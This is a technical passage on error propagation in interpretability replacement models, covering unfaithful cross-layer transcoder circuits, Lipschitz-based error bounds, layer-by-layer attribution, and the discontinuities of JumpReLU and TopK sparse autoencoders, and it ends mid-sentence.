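Cross-layer transcoders have more freedom, because a feature in an early layer can write directly to later ones. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows how this can hide a step of the computation. Its toy model has four inputs, a, b, c and d, each +1 or −1, and determines whether a differs from b and c also differs from d. The first layer computes

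u_1 = ReLU(a − b − 1), u_2 = ReLU(b − a − 1), u_3 = ReLU(c − d − 1), u_4 = ReLU(d − c − 1)

Exactly one of u_1 and u_2 is 1 if a and b differ, and both are 0 otherwise. The same is true of u_3 and u_4 for c and d. The second layer combines the results:

v = ReLU(u_1 + u_2 + u_3 + u_4 − 1)

For a = 1, b = −1, c = 1 and d = −1, we get u_1 = u_3 = 1 and v = 1. If d is 1 instead, u_3 and v are both 0.

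The trained CLT reproduced both layers' outputs perfectly on all 16 possible inputs. Yet none of its second-layer features was ever active. It used eight first-layer features as a lookup table and wrote v directly from there. Four of them recognised the four inputs for which the answer is 1. A formula for v that works in this way is

v = ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3) + ReLU(a − b − c + d − 3) + ReLU(b − a + c − d − 3) + ReLU(b − a − c + d − 3)

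Each term equals 1 on one of the four inputs and 0 on the other fifteen. The formula gives the right answer without using the intermediate values u_1 to u_4. A reader of the resulting circuit would conclude that the model computes v in one step.

Two tests show the difference. If we set u_1 to u_4 to zero between the layers, the original model always gives v = 0, but the CLT's v does not change. For the input a = 2, b = −1, c = 1 and d = 1, which is outside the 16, the original model computes u_1 = 2 and v = 1, while the one-step formula gives 0. Per-layer transcoders trained on the same toy model did find the intermediate step, since the second one read only u_1 to u_4.

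The sparsity penalty encourages the shortcut. Each active feature adds to the penalty, but having it write to further layers adds little more. In some CLTs, the penalty also grows with the length of a feature's decoder vectors, joined into one long vector. Four decoder vectors of length 1 have a joint length of √4 = 2, whereas four separate features with one such vector each have lengths that total 4. Skipping the second layer can therefore lower the training loss even when the reconstruction is no better.

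The evidence from real language models is indirect, because nobody knows their true circuits. In GPT-2 small, a CLT had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later layers, while per-layer transcoders used similar numbers throughout. The two methods also differed on how Gemma 2 2B continues the text of a well-known software licence. The CLT suggested that the model mostly looks up a memorised continuation, while the per-layer transcoders also showed general features for lists of present-tense verbs. Suppressing those features changed the model's prediction from "sell" to "selling", and had a similar effect on an invented licence, so the model probably does use this intermediate step. Shabalin and Piotrowski report a related pattern in two CLTs, which they too call preliminary: the more a feature writes to later layers, the less it tends to resemble any neuron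 in the original model, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93.

In the Boolean model, no check on clean inputs can detect the shortcut, even if it covers all 16 of them. In the original model, u_1 to u_4 always agree with a, b, c and d, so the second layer computes the same result from either set. The two sets can disagree in a replacement model whose first layer has an error.

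## How local errors combine across layers

The accumulated error after a layer includes error inherited from earlier layers and new error from the layer itself. To bound the total, we have to separate these two parts, which we can do in two ways.

### The recurrence

After layer l, the stream is g_l(h_(l−1)) in the original model and ĝ_l(ĥ_(l−1)) in the replacement model. Both the function and the input differ. We can change them one at a time by inserting an intermediate value, the new layer applied to the clean input:

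ĥ_l − h_l = [ĝ_l(ĥ_(l−1)) − ĝ_l(h_(l−1))] + [ĝ_l(h_(l−1)) − g_l(h_(l−1))]

The first bracket applies the same function to two inputs that lie e_(l−1) apart. If K̂_l is the Lipschitz constant of the new layer, the largest factor by which it can stretch a distance, this bracket has length at most K̂_l · e_(l−1). The second bracket is the local error on the clean input. By the triangle inequality, a sum of two vectors is no longer than their lengths added together, so

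e_l ≤ K̂_l · e_(l−1) + δ_l(h_(l−1))  (clean-input form)

We could equally insert the original layer applied to the shifted input. The same steps then give

e_l ≤ K_l · e_(l−1) + δ_l(ĥ_(l−1))  (shifted-input form)

where K_l is the Lipschitz constant of the original layer. Both forms appear in work on quantization. Xu (2026), in *Activation Sensitivity as a Unifying Principle for Post-Training Quantization*, proves the clean-input form. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LoopQ*, prove the shifted-input form for language models that run the same layers several times.

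Both models start from the same vectors, so e_0 = 0. Applying the recurrence three times gives

e_3 ≤ K_3 K_2 δ_1 + K_3 δ_2 + δ_3

and for L layers, e_L is at most the sum of all the terms δ_l · K_(l+1) · … · K_L. Each local error passes through all later layers, so we multiply it by all their constants. In the clean-input form, the constants are those of the new layers.

The lengths here cover the streams of all tokens together, so an error of length 0.01 on each of 100 tokens has a total length of √100 × 0.01 = 0.1. Researchers usually report averages over many prompts. The recurrence holds for these too if the constants hold for every prompt, because averaging both sides preserves the inequality.

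### What a check on clean data leaves out

A check on clean data measures the local error in the clean-input form, but that form also includes K̂_l, which depends on how the new layer behaves away from the clean data. The shifted-input form does not include K̂_l, but it uses the local error on inputs that only occur after earlier replacements. Combining the clean local error with the original layer's constant does not give a valid bound.

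Suppose the clean input to layer 2 is always 1 and the original layer doubles it. Its replacement computes 7x − 4.99. On the clean input, the replacement returns 2.01 instead of 2, so its local error is 0.01. If the replacement for layer 1 shifts the input to 1.1, the new layer 2 returns 2.71 instead of 2, and the accumulated error is 0.71.

| Calculation | Inherited part | Local part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
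| Clean-input form | 7 × 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.71 |
| Shifted-input form | 2 × 0.1 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Original constant with clean local error | 2 × 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.21 |

The last row is too small by 0.5. An exact expansion by Xu shows what is missing. If the original layer computes x + Wx, the new one computes x + (W + ΔW)x, and the clean input h has picked up an error d, then

ĥ_l − h_l = d + W d + ΔW h + ΔW d

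In the example, the corresponding terms are 0.1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.5. The original layer's constant covers d + W d and the clean check covers ΔW h, but neither covers ΔW d, the effect of the layer's change on the inherited error. This term is part of the inherited error in the clean-input form and part of the local error in the shifted-input form.

The four-feature transcoder that memorised (1, 1, 1) has the same problem. It makes no error on its training inputs, and the original layer's constant is 1. Shifting the input by 0.1 causes an error of about 0.17, which is more than the maximum of 0.1 calculated from those two figures.

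Papers on quantization often call the quantity that they minimise at each layer the reconstruction error, but they compute it on different inputs. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Post-Training Quantization*, describe three versions:

| Input to the original layer | Input to the new layer | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | Local error for the clean-input form |
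| Shifted | Shifted | Local error for the shifted-input form |
| Clean | Shifted | Accumulated error, including the inherited part |

The last version includes errors inherited from earlier layers, so it is not a local error. *When Does Compensating Inherited Quantization Error Help?* (Guo, 2026) studies a network bound that sums these differences, each multiplied by the constants of later layers. The bound is valid but loose because it counts inherited errors again at every layer.

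One can measure local errors on shifted inputs by running the replacement model up to the layer in question, but these measurements become outdated whenever an earlier replacement changes. Anyone who can run the whole replacement model can also measure e_L directly on the same prompts, so the recurrence is then mainly useful for showing where the error comes from.

Sometimes there are too many combinations to run. In *Layerwise Error Attribution for Fast and Robust Mixed-Precision Post-Training Quantization*, Houache, Traonmilin and Aujol (2026) chose one of six precisions for each of 36 blocks of an image-denoising network, which allows about 10^28 combinations. Their analysis uses shifted inputs, but their method scores each block on clean inputs. They justify this by starting from high precision, where the two kinds of input are almost the same. At an average of 4 bits per weight, the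 resulting network reached an image quality of 34.40 decibels, compared with 34.66 at full precision and 28.98 with 4 bits in every block. Clean local errors can therefore be a good guide to which layers need more precision, even though they don't bound the final error.

In the clean-input protocol, each transcoder takes its input from the original model, so its error stays at its clean value and clean local errors are enough for the bound. If attention still runs on the modified stream, errors from earlier layers pass only through the skip connections and the original attention, so the bound needs no constant for any transcoder. If attention also takes its input from the original model, the errors add up. However, this protocol doesn't test whether the replacements work without the original model.

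The two forms also differ in what researchers can reuse. The constants in the shifted-input form belong to the original model, so they stay valid when someone trains a new set of transcoders. *Towards a Compiler for Reals* (2014) uses this advantage for rounding errors. Its analysis of how errors propagate depends only on the ideal function, so it applies to every implementation of that function. Fang and colleagues note that the constant has to hold only on the straight line between the clean and the shifted state. It can therefore be much smaller than the largest stretch anywhere.

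For a cross-layer transcoder, the clean-input form needs a separate constant for each stream the transcoder reads, and each constant multiplies the accumulated error in its stream. The shifted-input form needs only one constant because the original layer reads only the latest stream, but its local error depends on the errors in all the earlier streams.

### Twelve layers

Suppose each of 12 layers has a local error of 0.01 and the same constant K, in either of the two valid forms. The bound is then

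0.01 · (1 + K + K² + … + K¹¹)

| K | Bound after 12 layers | Share due to layer 1 | Local error that would keep the bound at 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.07 | 4% | 0.017 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 8% | 0.01 |
| 1.1 | 0.21 | 13% | 0.0056 |
| 1.5 | 2.6 | 34% | 0.00047 |
| 2 | 41 | 50% | 0.00003 |

If K is below 1, the bound never exceeds δ/(1 − K), however deep the network is. For K = 0.9, this limit is 0.1. If K is above 1, the bound grows exponentially with depth, and errors in early layers contribute most to it. For K = 2, halving the local error of the first layer lowers the bound by about 10, while halving that of the last layer lowers it by only 0.005. Whether the bound is useful therefore depends largely on the constants of real transformer layers.

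The true error can be much smaller than the bound, because the bound depends on the lengths of the local errors but not on their directions. For K = 1, twelve errors of length 0.01 add up to 0.12 if they all point the same way. If they are perpendicular to each other and later layers leave them unchanged, their sum has length √12 × 0.01 ≈ 0.035. *Quantizing Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) similarly notes that the shifted-input form of the bound does not distinguish a steady bias from fluctuations that average out to zero.

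The accumulated error e_L also limits the output divergence. The final matrix turns the stream into a score for each possible next token. If no score changes by more than s, the logarithm of each token's probability changes by at most 2s, because the token's own score and the logarithm of the total by which the model divides each change by at most s. The KL divergence is an average of such changes, so it is also at most 2s. If the rows of the final matrix have length at most R, then s is at most R · e_L. With R = 1 and an accumulated error of 0.12, the KL divergence cannot exceed 0.24. If a model rescales the stream before the final matrix, the rescaling counts as one more layer, with its own constant and no local error.

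### The residual form

For a transformer, it is natural to treat the skip connection separately. Xu considers a network of blocks h_l = h_(l−1) + f_l(h_(l−1)), where quantization changes only f_l. Suppose each quantized block is K_l-Lipschitz, this time without its skip connection, and makes an error of at most ε_l on the clean input. Then

e_L ≤ sum over l of ε_l · (1 + K_(l+1)) · … · (1 + K_L)

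The proof follows the clean-input form, except that the skip connection also carries the inherited error through unchanged, which contributes e_(l−1). The same error changes the block's output by at most K_l · e_(l−1). Adding the new error, ε_l, gives e_l ≤ (1 + K_l) · e_(l−1) + ε_l. Xu's simulations use a single linear layer, so they do not test how tight the bound is for a deep network.

We can treat a transformer layer as two consecutive blocks, attention and the MLP, so the layer's factor is (1 + K_attention)(1 + K_MLP). If transcoders replace the MLPs, K_MLP becomes the transcoder's constant, and the attention blocks have no local error. Even if both constants are 0.1, each layer contributes a factor of 1.21, and twelve transcoders with an error of 0.01 each give a bound of about 0.42.

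The factor 1 + K, where K is the block's Lipschitz constant, is never less than 1, so the residual form of the bound can't show that a layer shrinks an error. Suppose each block computes f(x) = −0.5x and each layer adds a local error of 0.01. The block's constant is 0.5, so the residual form uses a factor of 1.5 and bounds the total error after 12 layers at about 2.6. With the skip connection, the whole layer computes x − 0.5x = 0.5x, which has a constant of 0.5. Using that constant instead lowers the bound to about 0.02. The residual form is convenient when only the blocks' constants are known, but it misses any cancellation between a block and its skip connection.

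Numerical analysts use the same kind of recurrence for differential equations. *A Global Error Bound for One Step Methods* covers methods such as Euler's, which repeatedly replaces the current value U with U + h · f(t, U), where h is the step size. This resembles a residual layer, except that the update is scaled by the small factor h. If f has Lipschitz constant K, each step multiplies errors by at most 1 + hK. Over the T/h steps needed to cover a time T, the combined factor stays below e^(KT), however small the steps are. Halving the step size also cuts Euler's error per step to about a quarter while only doubling the number of steps, so good local accuracy leads to good global accuracy. A trained transformer has a fixed number of layers and no step size to reduce, so only smaller local errors or smaller constants can improve the bound.

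### Replacing the layers one after another

The bounds so far depend on Lipschitz constants. There is also an exact way to divide the final error among the layers. Let F_k be the output of a network in which the first k layers are replacements and the rest are original. F_0 is then the original model's output and F_L the replacement model's. Their difference is

F_L − F_0 = (F_1 − F_0) + (F_2 − F_1) + … + (F_L − F_(L−1))

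This is a telescoping sum, in which all the intermediate outputs cancel. The identity holds for any network and any size of error.

Each term comes from replacing one layer. The networks behind F_(k−1) and F_k have the same first k − 1 layers, so layer k receives the same shifted input in both. One network applies g_k and the other ĝ_k, and the original later layers carry the difference to the output, so the length of the term is at most δ_k(ĥ_(k−1)) · K_(k+1) · … · K_L. Adding these bounds gives the shifted-input form again. *When Bits Break Recourse* (2026) uses this argument to bound the effect of quantization on a model's output scores. If we replace the layers from last to first instead, each new layer receives its clean input and the later layers are already replacements, which gives the clean-input form.

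The same sum works for any single number that we can compute for each partly replaced model, such as its cross-entropy or its KL divergence from the original. Suppose a four-layer model gives the following results:

| Layers replaced | None | 1 | 1 to 2 | 1 to 3 | 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 3.00 | 3.02 | 3.03 | 3.45 | 3.47 |

The loss rises by 0.47 in total, and 0.42 of that appears when the replacement for layer 3 is added. To find out why, we can replace layer 3 alone in the original model. If the loss again rises by about 0.4, the replacement is poor even on clean inputs. If it rises by only 0.05, the replacement works on clean inputs but fails on inputs shifted by the replacements for layers 1 and 2. In that case, training it on shifted inputs or improving the earlier replacements might help.

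For L layers, this takes L + 1 models, including the original and the full replacement. Some terms may be negative, because one replacement can partly undo another's error. A small total therefore doesn't show that every term is small.

The amount of error attributed to each layer can also depend on the order of replacement. In the earlier example, the original output is 2, replacing only layer 1 gives 2.2, replacing only layer 2 gives 2.01, and replacing both gives 2.71. If we replace layer 1 first, it accounts for 0.2 of the error and layer 2 for 0.51. If we replace layer 2 first, it accounts for 0.01 and layer 1 for 0.70. Both divisions add up to 0.71, but each assigns the interaction of 0.5 to the layer replaced second. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) instead writes the effect of editing several layers as the sum of the effects of editing each layer alone,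 plus a remainder for the interaction. Here that would be 0.2 + 0.01 + 0.5, which doesn't depend on the order but leaves most of the error unassigned to either layer.

### Passing on an error allowance

The telescoping sum explains errors on prompts that someone has already run. To guarantee a bound without running the full replacement model, each layer's check has to cover all the inputs that earlier replacements might produce. This is possible if every layer has an error allowance:

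1. Start with an allowance of r_0 = 0.
2. At layer l, find a bound D_l on the local error that holds for every input within distance r_(l−1) of the clean input.
3. Set r_l = K_l · r_(l−1) + D_l and pass this allowance on to the next layer.

If the accumulated error before layer l is at most r_(l−1), the shifted input lies in the region the check covered. The shifted-input form then shows that the accumulated error after the layer is at most r_l. The first allowance is correct, so by induction all the later ones are too.

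For example, suppose the local error at distance r from the clean inputs is at most 0.01 + 0.1r, and every original layer has K = 1.1. Then

r_l = 1.1 · r_(l−1) + 0.01 + 0.1 · r_(l−1) = 1.2 · r_(l−1) + 0.01

The allowance is 0.01 after the first layer, 0.022 after the second, 0.036 after the third and about 0.40 after the twelfth. If the local error had stayed at 0.01, its value on clean inputs, the allowance after the twelfth layer would have been 0.21. The difference arises because the replacements become less accurate away from clean inputs.

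A check over a region can also reveal a sudden change that no clean input triggers. Suppose the replacement for layer 5 has an extra feature that switches on at a distance of 0.05 and adds an error of 0.5. The allowance after layer 4 is about 0.054, so the check at layer 5 has to include this feature. If the formula for the other errors still holds at larger distances, the final bound rises from 0.40 to about 2.2. A smaller error in the first four layers could keep the allowance below 0.05, where the feature stays off.

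This procedure restores two premises of the compiler proof, coverage and matching interfaces. It does not restore transitivity in its original form, because the allowance usually grows from layer to layer, but it tracks that growth. The guarantee holds for the prompts whose clean activations the checks covered. Extending it to all prompts would require regions that surround every possible clean activation.

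*Bisimulations for Neural Network Reduction* (Prabhakar, 2021) gives a proof of this kind for networks in which groups of neurons are merged into one. If the neurons in each group have the same activation function, the same bias and the same total incoming weight from every group in the previous layer, merging doesn't change what the network computes. These exact steps combine without error, as in a compiler. If the biases and totals differ slightly, a layer turns an input error of ε into an output error of at most aε + b. The term b depends on how much the merged neurons differ, and a is the number of neurons in the previous layer times the largest weight times the Lipschitz constant of the activation function.

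Prabhakar's proof also shows how much a mismatch between interfaces can loosen a bound. Each step guarantees that every neuron is within ε of its group's value, but the next step assumes a limit on how far two neurons in the same group can differ, which may be 2ε. The proof therefore doubles the allowance at each layer. With 100 neurons per layer, weights of at most 0.1 and ReLU activations, a is 10, and the allowance grows by a factor of about 20 per layer. The induction is correct, but such a bound quickly becomes too large to be useful.

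Rounding errors in ordinary programs are an easier case. In *Numerical Fuzz*, Kellison and Hsu (2024) designed a programming language in which a function's type records its sensitivity, meaning how much its ideal version can magnify errors, and how much error its rounding can add. If one step has a rounding error of u and the next has a sensitivity of s and a rounding error of u′, their combined error is at most s · u + u′. For instance, a program can compute a fourth power by squaring a number twice, rounding after each step. Squaring doubles a small relative error, so the bound is 2u + u = 3u. If the input already has an error of v, the bound becomes 3u + 4v.

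This is the shifted-input form, but it needs no extra check on shifted inputs here because the rounding error is at most u for every number in the normal range, including numbers that already contain an error. A sparse replacement has no such uniform limit, so D_l has to be found for each layer and region. Sampling cannot establish D_l, because a region around an activation with thousands of coordinates contains far more directions than any sample can cover.

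Once the allowances exist, a change to one replacement doesn't always require a new proof for the whole network. *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks* (2020) describes a proof as a chain of regions, where each layer must map its region into the next one. If a changed layer still does this with the old regions, the rest of the proof remains valid. In a replacement model, someone can therefore retrain the transcoder at layer 5 and recheck only that layer, as long as the new allowance after it is no larger than the old one. If it is larger, the checks continue through the following layers until an allowance falls back within its old limit.

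It may also be impossible to prove that the activations stay within a useful region. *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2019) proposes building the region from the activations in the training data and proving the property only inside it. A monitor then checks the activations while the network runs and warns if one falls outside the region. The same method could work for a replacement model, but the guarantee would cover only the prompts that cause no warning.

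## Lipschitz constants of transformers and of sparse replacements

The error bounds grow with depth at a rate that depends on the Lipschitz constants of real layers. The shifted-input form of the bound uses the constants of the original layers, and the clean-input form uses those of the replacements.

### Building a bound from parts

Most of a network consists of simple operations whose constants we know. For a matrix W, the constant is its spectral norm ‖W‖, the largest factor by which W stretches any vector. ReLU has a constant of 1, because it never moves two numbers further apart. Two rules give bounds for combinations, where Lip(f) is the Lipschitz constant of f:

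Lip(f + g) ≤ Lip(f) + Lip(g)

Lip(f followed by g) ≤ Lip(f) · Lip(g)

An MLP multiplies by a matrix W_1, applies ReLU and multiplies by W_2, so its Lipschitz constant is at most ‖W_2‖ · ‖W_1‖. If the two norms are 3 and 2, the bound is 6. The skip connection adds 1, which raises the bound to 7.

The true constant can be much smaller than the product of the layers' constants. Suppose W_1 multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and the second by 0.1, and W_2 does the reverse. Each matrix has a norm of 10, so the product rule gives 100, but applying both leaves every vector unchanged, so the true constant is 1. The product rule is exact only if W_1 sends a direction it stretches most to one that W_2 stretches most. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) say that the product over a whole network's layers takes little compute but is typically far too pessimistic. Computing the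 exact constant is NP-hard even for fully connected networks, so it is infeasible for large ones.

### Attention has no global constant

Attention gives each token a weighted average of vectors computed from the tokens it can attend to. The weight of token j in token i's average is proportional to the exponential of the dot product of their two vectors, after each is multiplied by a learned matrix. Changing one token therefore changes both the vectors being averaged and their weights.

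Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that this operation has no finite constant. Their argument is easiest to follow when each token is a single number and the learned matrices are all 1. If token i is 0, all its dot products are 0, so it gives every token the same weight. Its output then changes with its own value at the rate

variance of all N tokens + 1/N

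For the tokens 0, s and −s, this rate is 2s²/3 + 1/3, which equals 1 for s = 1, 67 for s = 10 and 6,667 for s = 100. If s is large, a slight increase in the first token moves nearly all its attention to s, and a slight decrease moves it to −s. Since s can be arbitrarily large, no Lipschitz constant holds for every input.

A Lipschitz constant does exist on any bounded region. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) relies on this restriction and argues that it matters little in practice because a model has only finitely many possible inputs. But the constant depends on the size of the region, which that argument doesn't establish.

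Normalisation gives a more useful bound. Transformers rescale each token's vector before attention, commonly with RMSNorm, which scales the vector to a fixed length and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor. Attention therefore receives vectors of limited length, however long the originals were. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (Castin, Ablin and Peyré, 2023) proves that for n such vectors, attention's Lipschitz constant grows at most in proportion to √n.

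However, the rescaling step has its own constant, which is large for short vectors. Dividing by length moves two vectors of length 0.01 that differ only in direction about 100 times further apart. The combined constant for normalisation and attention is therefore moderate only if the stream stays well away from zero. The error allowances from the layer-by-layer proof can guarantee this. If a token's clean vector has length 10 and the allowance is 1, its shifted vector has length at least 9, and dividing by length multiplies distances by at most 1/9.

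In *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026) need similar layer-by-layer tracking even for a transformer designed to be stable. Their attention layer doesn't enlarge a change to the query token if the other tokens stay fixed and the layer's update is small enough. How small the update must be depends on the region the layer's inputs come from, so they have to work out each layer's input region from the previous layer's.

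A bound can also use the attention weights themselves. Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, show that a small change in the input of one attention head grows by at most a factor of

‖W_V‖ · (‖P‖ + 2 · ‖X‖² · ‖A‖ · s)

Here X contains the token vectors, P contains the attention weights, and W_V and A are learned matrices. The number s measures how strongly the most responsive token's attention weights change when its dot products change. It reaches its maximum of 0.5 when a token divides its attention equally between two others. If 99% goes to one token and 1% to another, s is about 0.02, and if the attention spreads evenly over 100 tokens, s is 0.01. On 5,000 images, this bound was tighter than earlier ones for every attention head of a large image transformer. However, it applies only at one input. A bound for a region requires the formula's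 largest value in that region, where the weights may be quite different.

### Transformers trained with an enforced bound

Language models normally train without any limit on their constants. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, tested how well a transformer can perform with one. They removed the normalisation layers, changed the scaling inside attention, and limited the norm of every weight matrix after each training step. They also replaced the usual skip connection, x + block(x), with a weighted average:

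(1 − 1/N) · x + (1/N) · block(x)

where N is the number of layers. If the block has a constant of 1, the average also has a constant of at most 1, whereas the usual sum could double distances at every layer.

The table shows results for models with 145 million parameters. Accuracy is the share of next tokens in internet text that the model predicts correctly.

| Bound on the whole network | Accuracy | Largest activation observed |
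|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21.2% | 14 |
| 10^110 | 36.5% | 292 |
| 10^264 | 39.5% | 160 |
| None (ordinary model) | 39.4% | 148,480 |

The model with the bound of 10^264 also needed four times as much training text as the ordinary one. A much smaller transformer, trained on Shakespeare, reached 60% accuracy with a bound below 2, so a low bound is not always so hard to achieve.

The bound grows so quickly because matching the ordinary model required matrices with norms of up to 16. The two matrices of a single MLP can then contribute a factor of about 250, and the weighted average only divides this by N. The constant for attention also depends on the size of the activations, so the calculation has to bound the activations first, and that bound also grows from layer to layer.

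A factor of 10^264 is useless for propagating errors. Spread evenly over 12 layers, it would still be 10^22 per layer. An error at the start of the network would have to be smaller than 10^−264 to guarantee an accumulated error below 1.

On ordinary text, the model doesn't stretch distances by anything close to a factor of 10^264. Newhouse and colleagues found no activation above 160 in a batch of 393,000 tokens, so two activations from that batch differ by at most 320 in any coordinate. If the network had stretched the distance between two of these inputs by 10^264, they would have started about 10^−262 apart. The model also predicted text well despite doing its matrix multiplications with 8-bit numbers, whose rounding errors are vastly larger than that.

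There are two possible reasons for the gap. The bound may be loose, because the worst directions of successive layers don't line up, or the network may have a few very sensitive inputs that are far from any ordinary text. Newhouse and colleagues suspect that the bound is loose, but a small maximum on one batch can't rule out sensitive inputs.

Smaller bounds may still be informative. In the same work, two small image classifiers had bounds of 15 and 7,619, but both were about 45% accurate. The one with the lower bound kept more of its accuracy when the images were altered to mislead it. They were also trained with different algorithms, so the bound may not be the only reason.

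### What sampled Jacobians show

We can measure how much the network amplifies small changes at real activations instead of calculating a bound. The spectral norm of the Jacobian at an input is the largest factor by which the network can amplify a very small change to that input. For a differentiable function, the Lipschitz constant on a convex region is the largest such norm in the region. A sample of activations can miss the maximum, so it gives only a lower bound on the constant, but the recurrence requires an upper bound.

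For example, the function x + 100 · ReLU(x − 3) has a slope of 1 below x = 3 and 101 above it. Estimating its Lipschitz constant from samples between 0 and 2.9 would give 1, however many samples were used.

In the attention layers of BERT and GPT-2, Castin and colleagues found that the largest stretch grew roughly with the fourth root of the number of tokens on excerpts of real text, and with the square root on inputs constructed to be sensitive. Going from 100 to 10,000 tokens would multiply the stretch by about 3 on real text and by 10 on the constructed inputs. Brau and colleagues note that harmful perturbations take little computation to find but rarely occur by chance, which is why tests on known cases give no guarantee.

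If the errors are small and the activations resemble the sample, the typical stretch measured from sampled Jacobians predicts error growth better than a bound of 10^264, but it can't replace K_l in a proof.

### Replacements that jump

For a ReLU transcoder, the product rule bounds the Lipschitz constant by ‖W_dec‖ · ‖W_enc‖. This bound may be loose because it allows all the features to be active at once. If 100 features read from and write to the same direction with weight 1, the bound is 100, but at an input where only three are active, the slope is 3.

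JumpReLU and TopK are discontinuous, so they have no finite Lipschitz constant. With a JumpReLU threshold of 0.5, moving a feature's score from 0.49 to 0.51 changes its activation from 0 to 0.51, which is about 25 times the change in the score. Moving the score from 0.4999 to 0.5001 makes the ratio about 2,500. The ratio grows without bound as the two scores approach the threshold from opposite sides.

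The output of TopK jumps when two scores change places. Suppose k = 1 and the scores of two features change from (1.01, 1.00) to (1.00, 1.01). The activations then change from (1.01, 0) to (0, 1.01), which is 101 times as large as the change in the scores.

Sampled Jacobians don't detect the jumps in JumpReLU. Its slope is 0 below the threshold and 1 above it, so a sample doesn't reveal the jump unless it falls exactly on the threshold.

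The size of a jump also sets a minimum for the worst-case local error. The original layer g is continuous. Suppose its replacement ĝ jumps at a point p, so that its output approaches a from one side and b from the other, with ‖a − b‖ = J. The output of g approaches g(p) from both sides. By the triangle inequality,

J = ‖a − b‖ ≤ ‖a − g(p)‖ + ‖g(p) − b‖

At least one of the two terms on the right must be J/2 or more, so on that side of the jump the local error gets arbitrarily close to J/2 or exceeds it. The worst-case local error on any region around p is therefore at least J/2, however small the region and however well the replacement was trained.

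For a JumpReLU feature, J is the threshold times the length of the feature's decoder direction. With a threshold of 0.5 and a length of 1, the worst-case error is at least 0.25. For TopK, J is the score at which two features change places times the distance between their decoder directions, so the jump is small when the two features write nearly the same vector.

If a region contains a jump, the constant K̂_l is infinite there and the clean-input form of the recurrence gives no bound. The shifted-input form still gives one, because it counts the jump as part of the local error. But if the allowance at a layer lets the input reach a jump, D_l is at least J/2, even if the replacement is almost perfect on clean inputs. A guarantee then depends on how close real activations come to these jumps.

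### Features near the cutoff

Li (2026) measured this in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, using TopK SAEs at adjacent layers of two small language models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M. Each SAE keeps 16 or 32 of its 32,768 features. Li removed one active feature at a time from the first layer's activation, ran the next layer of the model, and compared the features the second SAE selected before and after the removal.

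| After removing one feature | Five TopK pairs | One ReLU pair |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in which a feature at the next layer switched on or off | 74–89% | 69% |
| Share of the squared change in activations due to those features | 73–84% | 5% |
| Median error of a prediction from derivatives, relative to the true change | 0.74–0.80 | 0.075 |

In the ReLU pair, features switched on and off almost as often as in the TopK pairs, but they passed through zero gradually and contributed little. When a feature switched in the TopK pairs, its activation typically changed 6 to 10 times as much as its score.

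Removing a feature is a fairly large change. When Li instead reduced a feature's activation by 10%, the TopK selection changed in 19% to 25% of cases. This smaller change is probably a better guide to the effect of a small error from an earlier replacement, although such an error may not point along a feature's direction.

The prediction from derivatives assumes that the selected features stay the same. Li also tried adding the predicted changes to all the scores and then selecting the top features again. On the main Pythia-70M pair, this lowered the median error from 0.74 to 0.12. So the derivatives predicted the scores quite well, and most of the error came from ignoring the jumps that occur when the selected features change.

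Li's measurements also illustrate the J/2 argument. In the TopK pairs, the features that switched on or off typically changed the SAE's reconstruction by 1.25 to 1.72 times as much as the model's activation changed. The activation did not jump, so the SAE's reconstruction error had to change in the opposite direction. A replacement model passes the reconstruction to the next layer without that error, so it passes on the jump too. Li tested something similar by passing the predicted change in an SAE's reconstruction through a second layer. The relative error at the third layer was 0.88, or 1.00 with the new selection, compared with 0.05 when the predicted change stayed in the residual stream throughout.

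### A bound for SAEs on shifted activations

Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026), in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, studied SAEs whose inputs drift for another reason. They pruned language models, which means setting many of their weights to zero, and kept using SAEs trained on the original models. If pruning shifts an activation from x to x′ = x + d and the SAE f has a Lipschitz constant of L, then

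‖x′ − f(x′)‖ ≤ ‖x − f(x)‖ + (1 + L) · ‖d‖

The shift moves the vector that the SAE should reconstruct by ‖d‖ and moves the reconstruction by at most L · ‖d‖. If the clean error is 0.01, ‖d‖ is 0.1 and L is 2, the error after the shift is at most 0.01 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.31.

This would give the local error on a shifted input, the missing quantity in the shifted-input form, from a measurement on the clean input. For an SAE on the stream after layer l, the shift is at most K_l · e_(l−1), so someone who knew L could calculate the bound without running the replacement model.

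However, Gupte and colleagues assume that L exists, and their justification covers only activation functions that have a Lipschitz constant themselves, such as ReLU. Their main experiments use Gemma Scope, a collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models and the predecessor of Gemma Scope 2. These are JumpReLU SAEs, so they have no finite L, and the bound as stated doesn't apply to them.

In the experiments, removing half the weights of Gemma 2 2B lowered the average explained variance of the SAEs from 0.88 to 0.79 when the pruning method used only the size of each weight. Wanda and SparseGPT, which also use the layer's inputs, lowered it only to 0.86 and 0.85. This broadly agrees with the theory, in which the damage depends on how far the activations shift. But the theory also predicts that SparseGPT, which approximates the shift most closely, will do better than Wanda, and on this measure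 it did slightly worse.

The SAEs in the middle layers degraded most, although pruning caused the smallest local shifts there. Gupte and colleagues attribute this to shifts accumulated from earlier layers. The formula can account for these accumulated shifts only if d is the whole shift that reaches the SAE, not just the local shift.

We can repair the bound for JumpReLU by counting the jumps separately. If a feature stays on the same side of its threshold θ_j, its activation changes by no more than its score. If it crosses, its activation changes by at most the change in its score plus θ_j. With L now standing for ‖W_dec‖ · ‖W_enc‖ and v_j for the decoder direction of feature j, this gives

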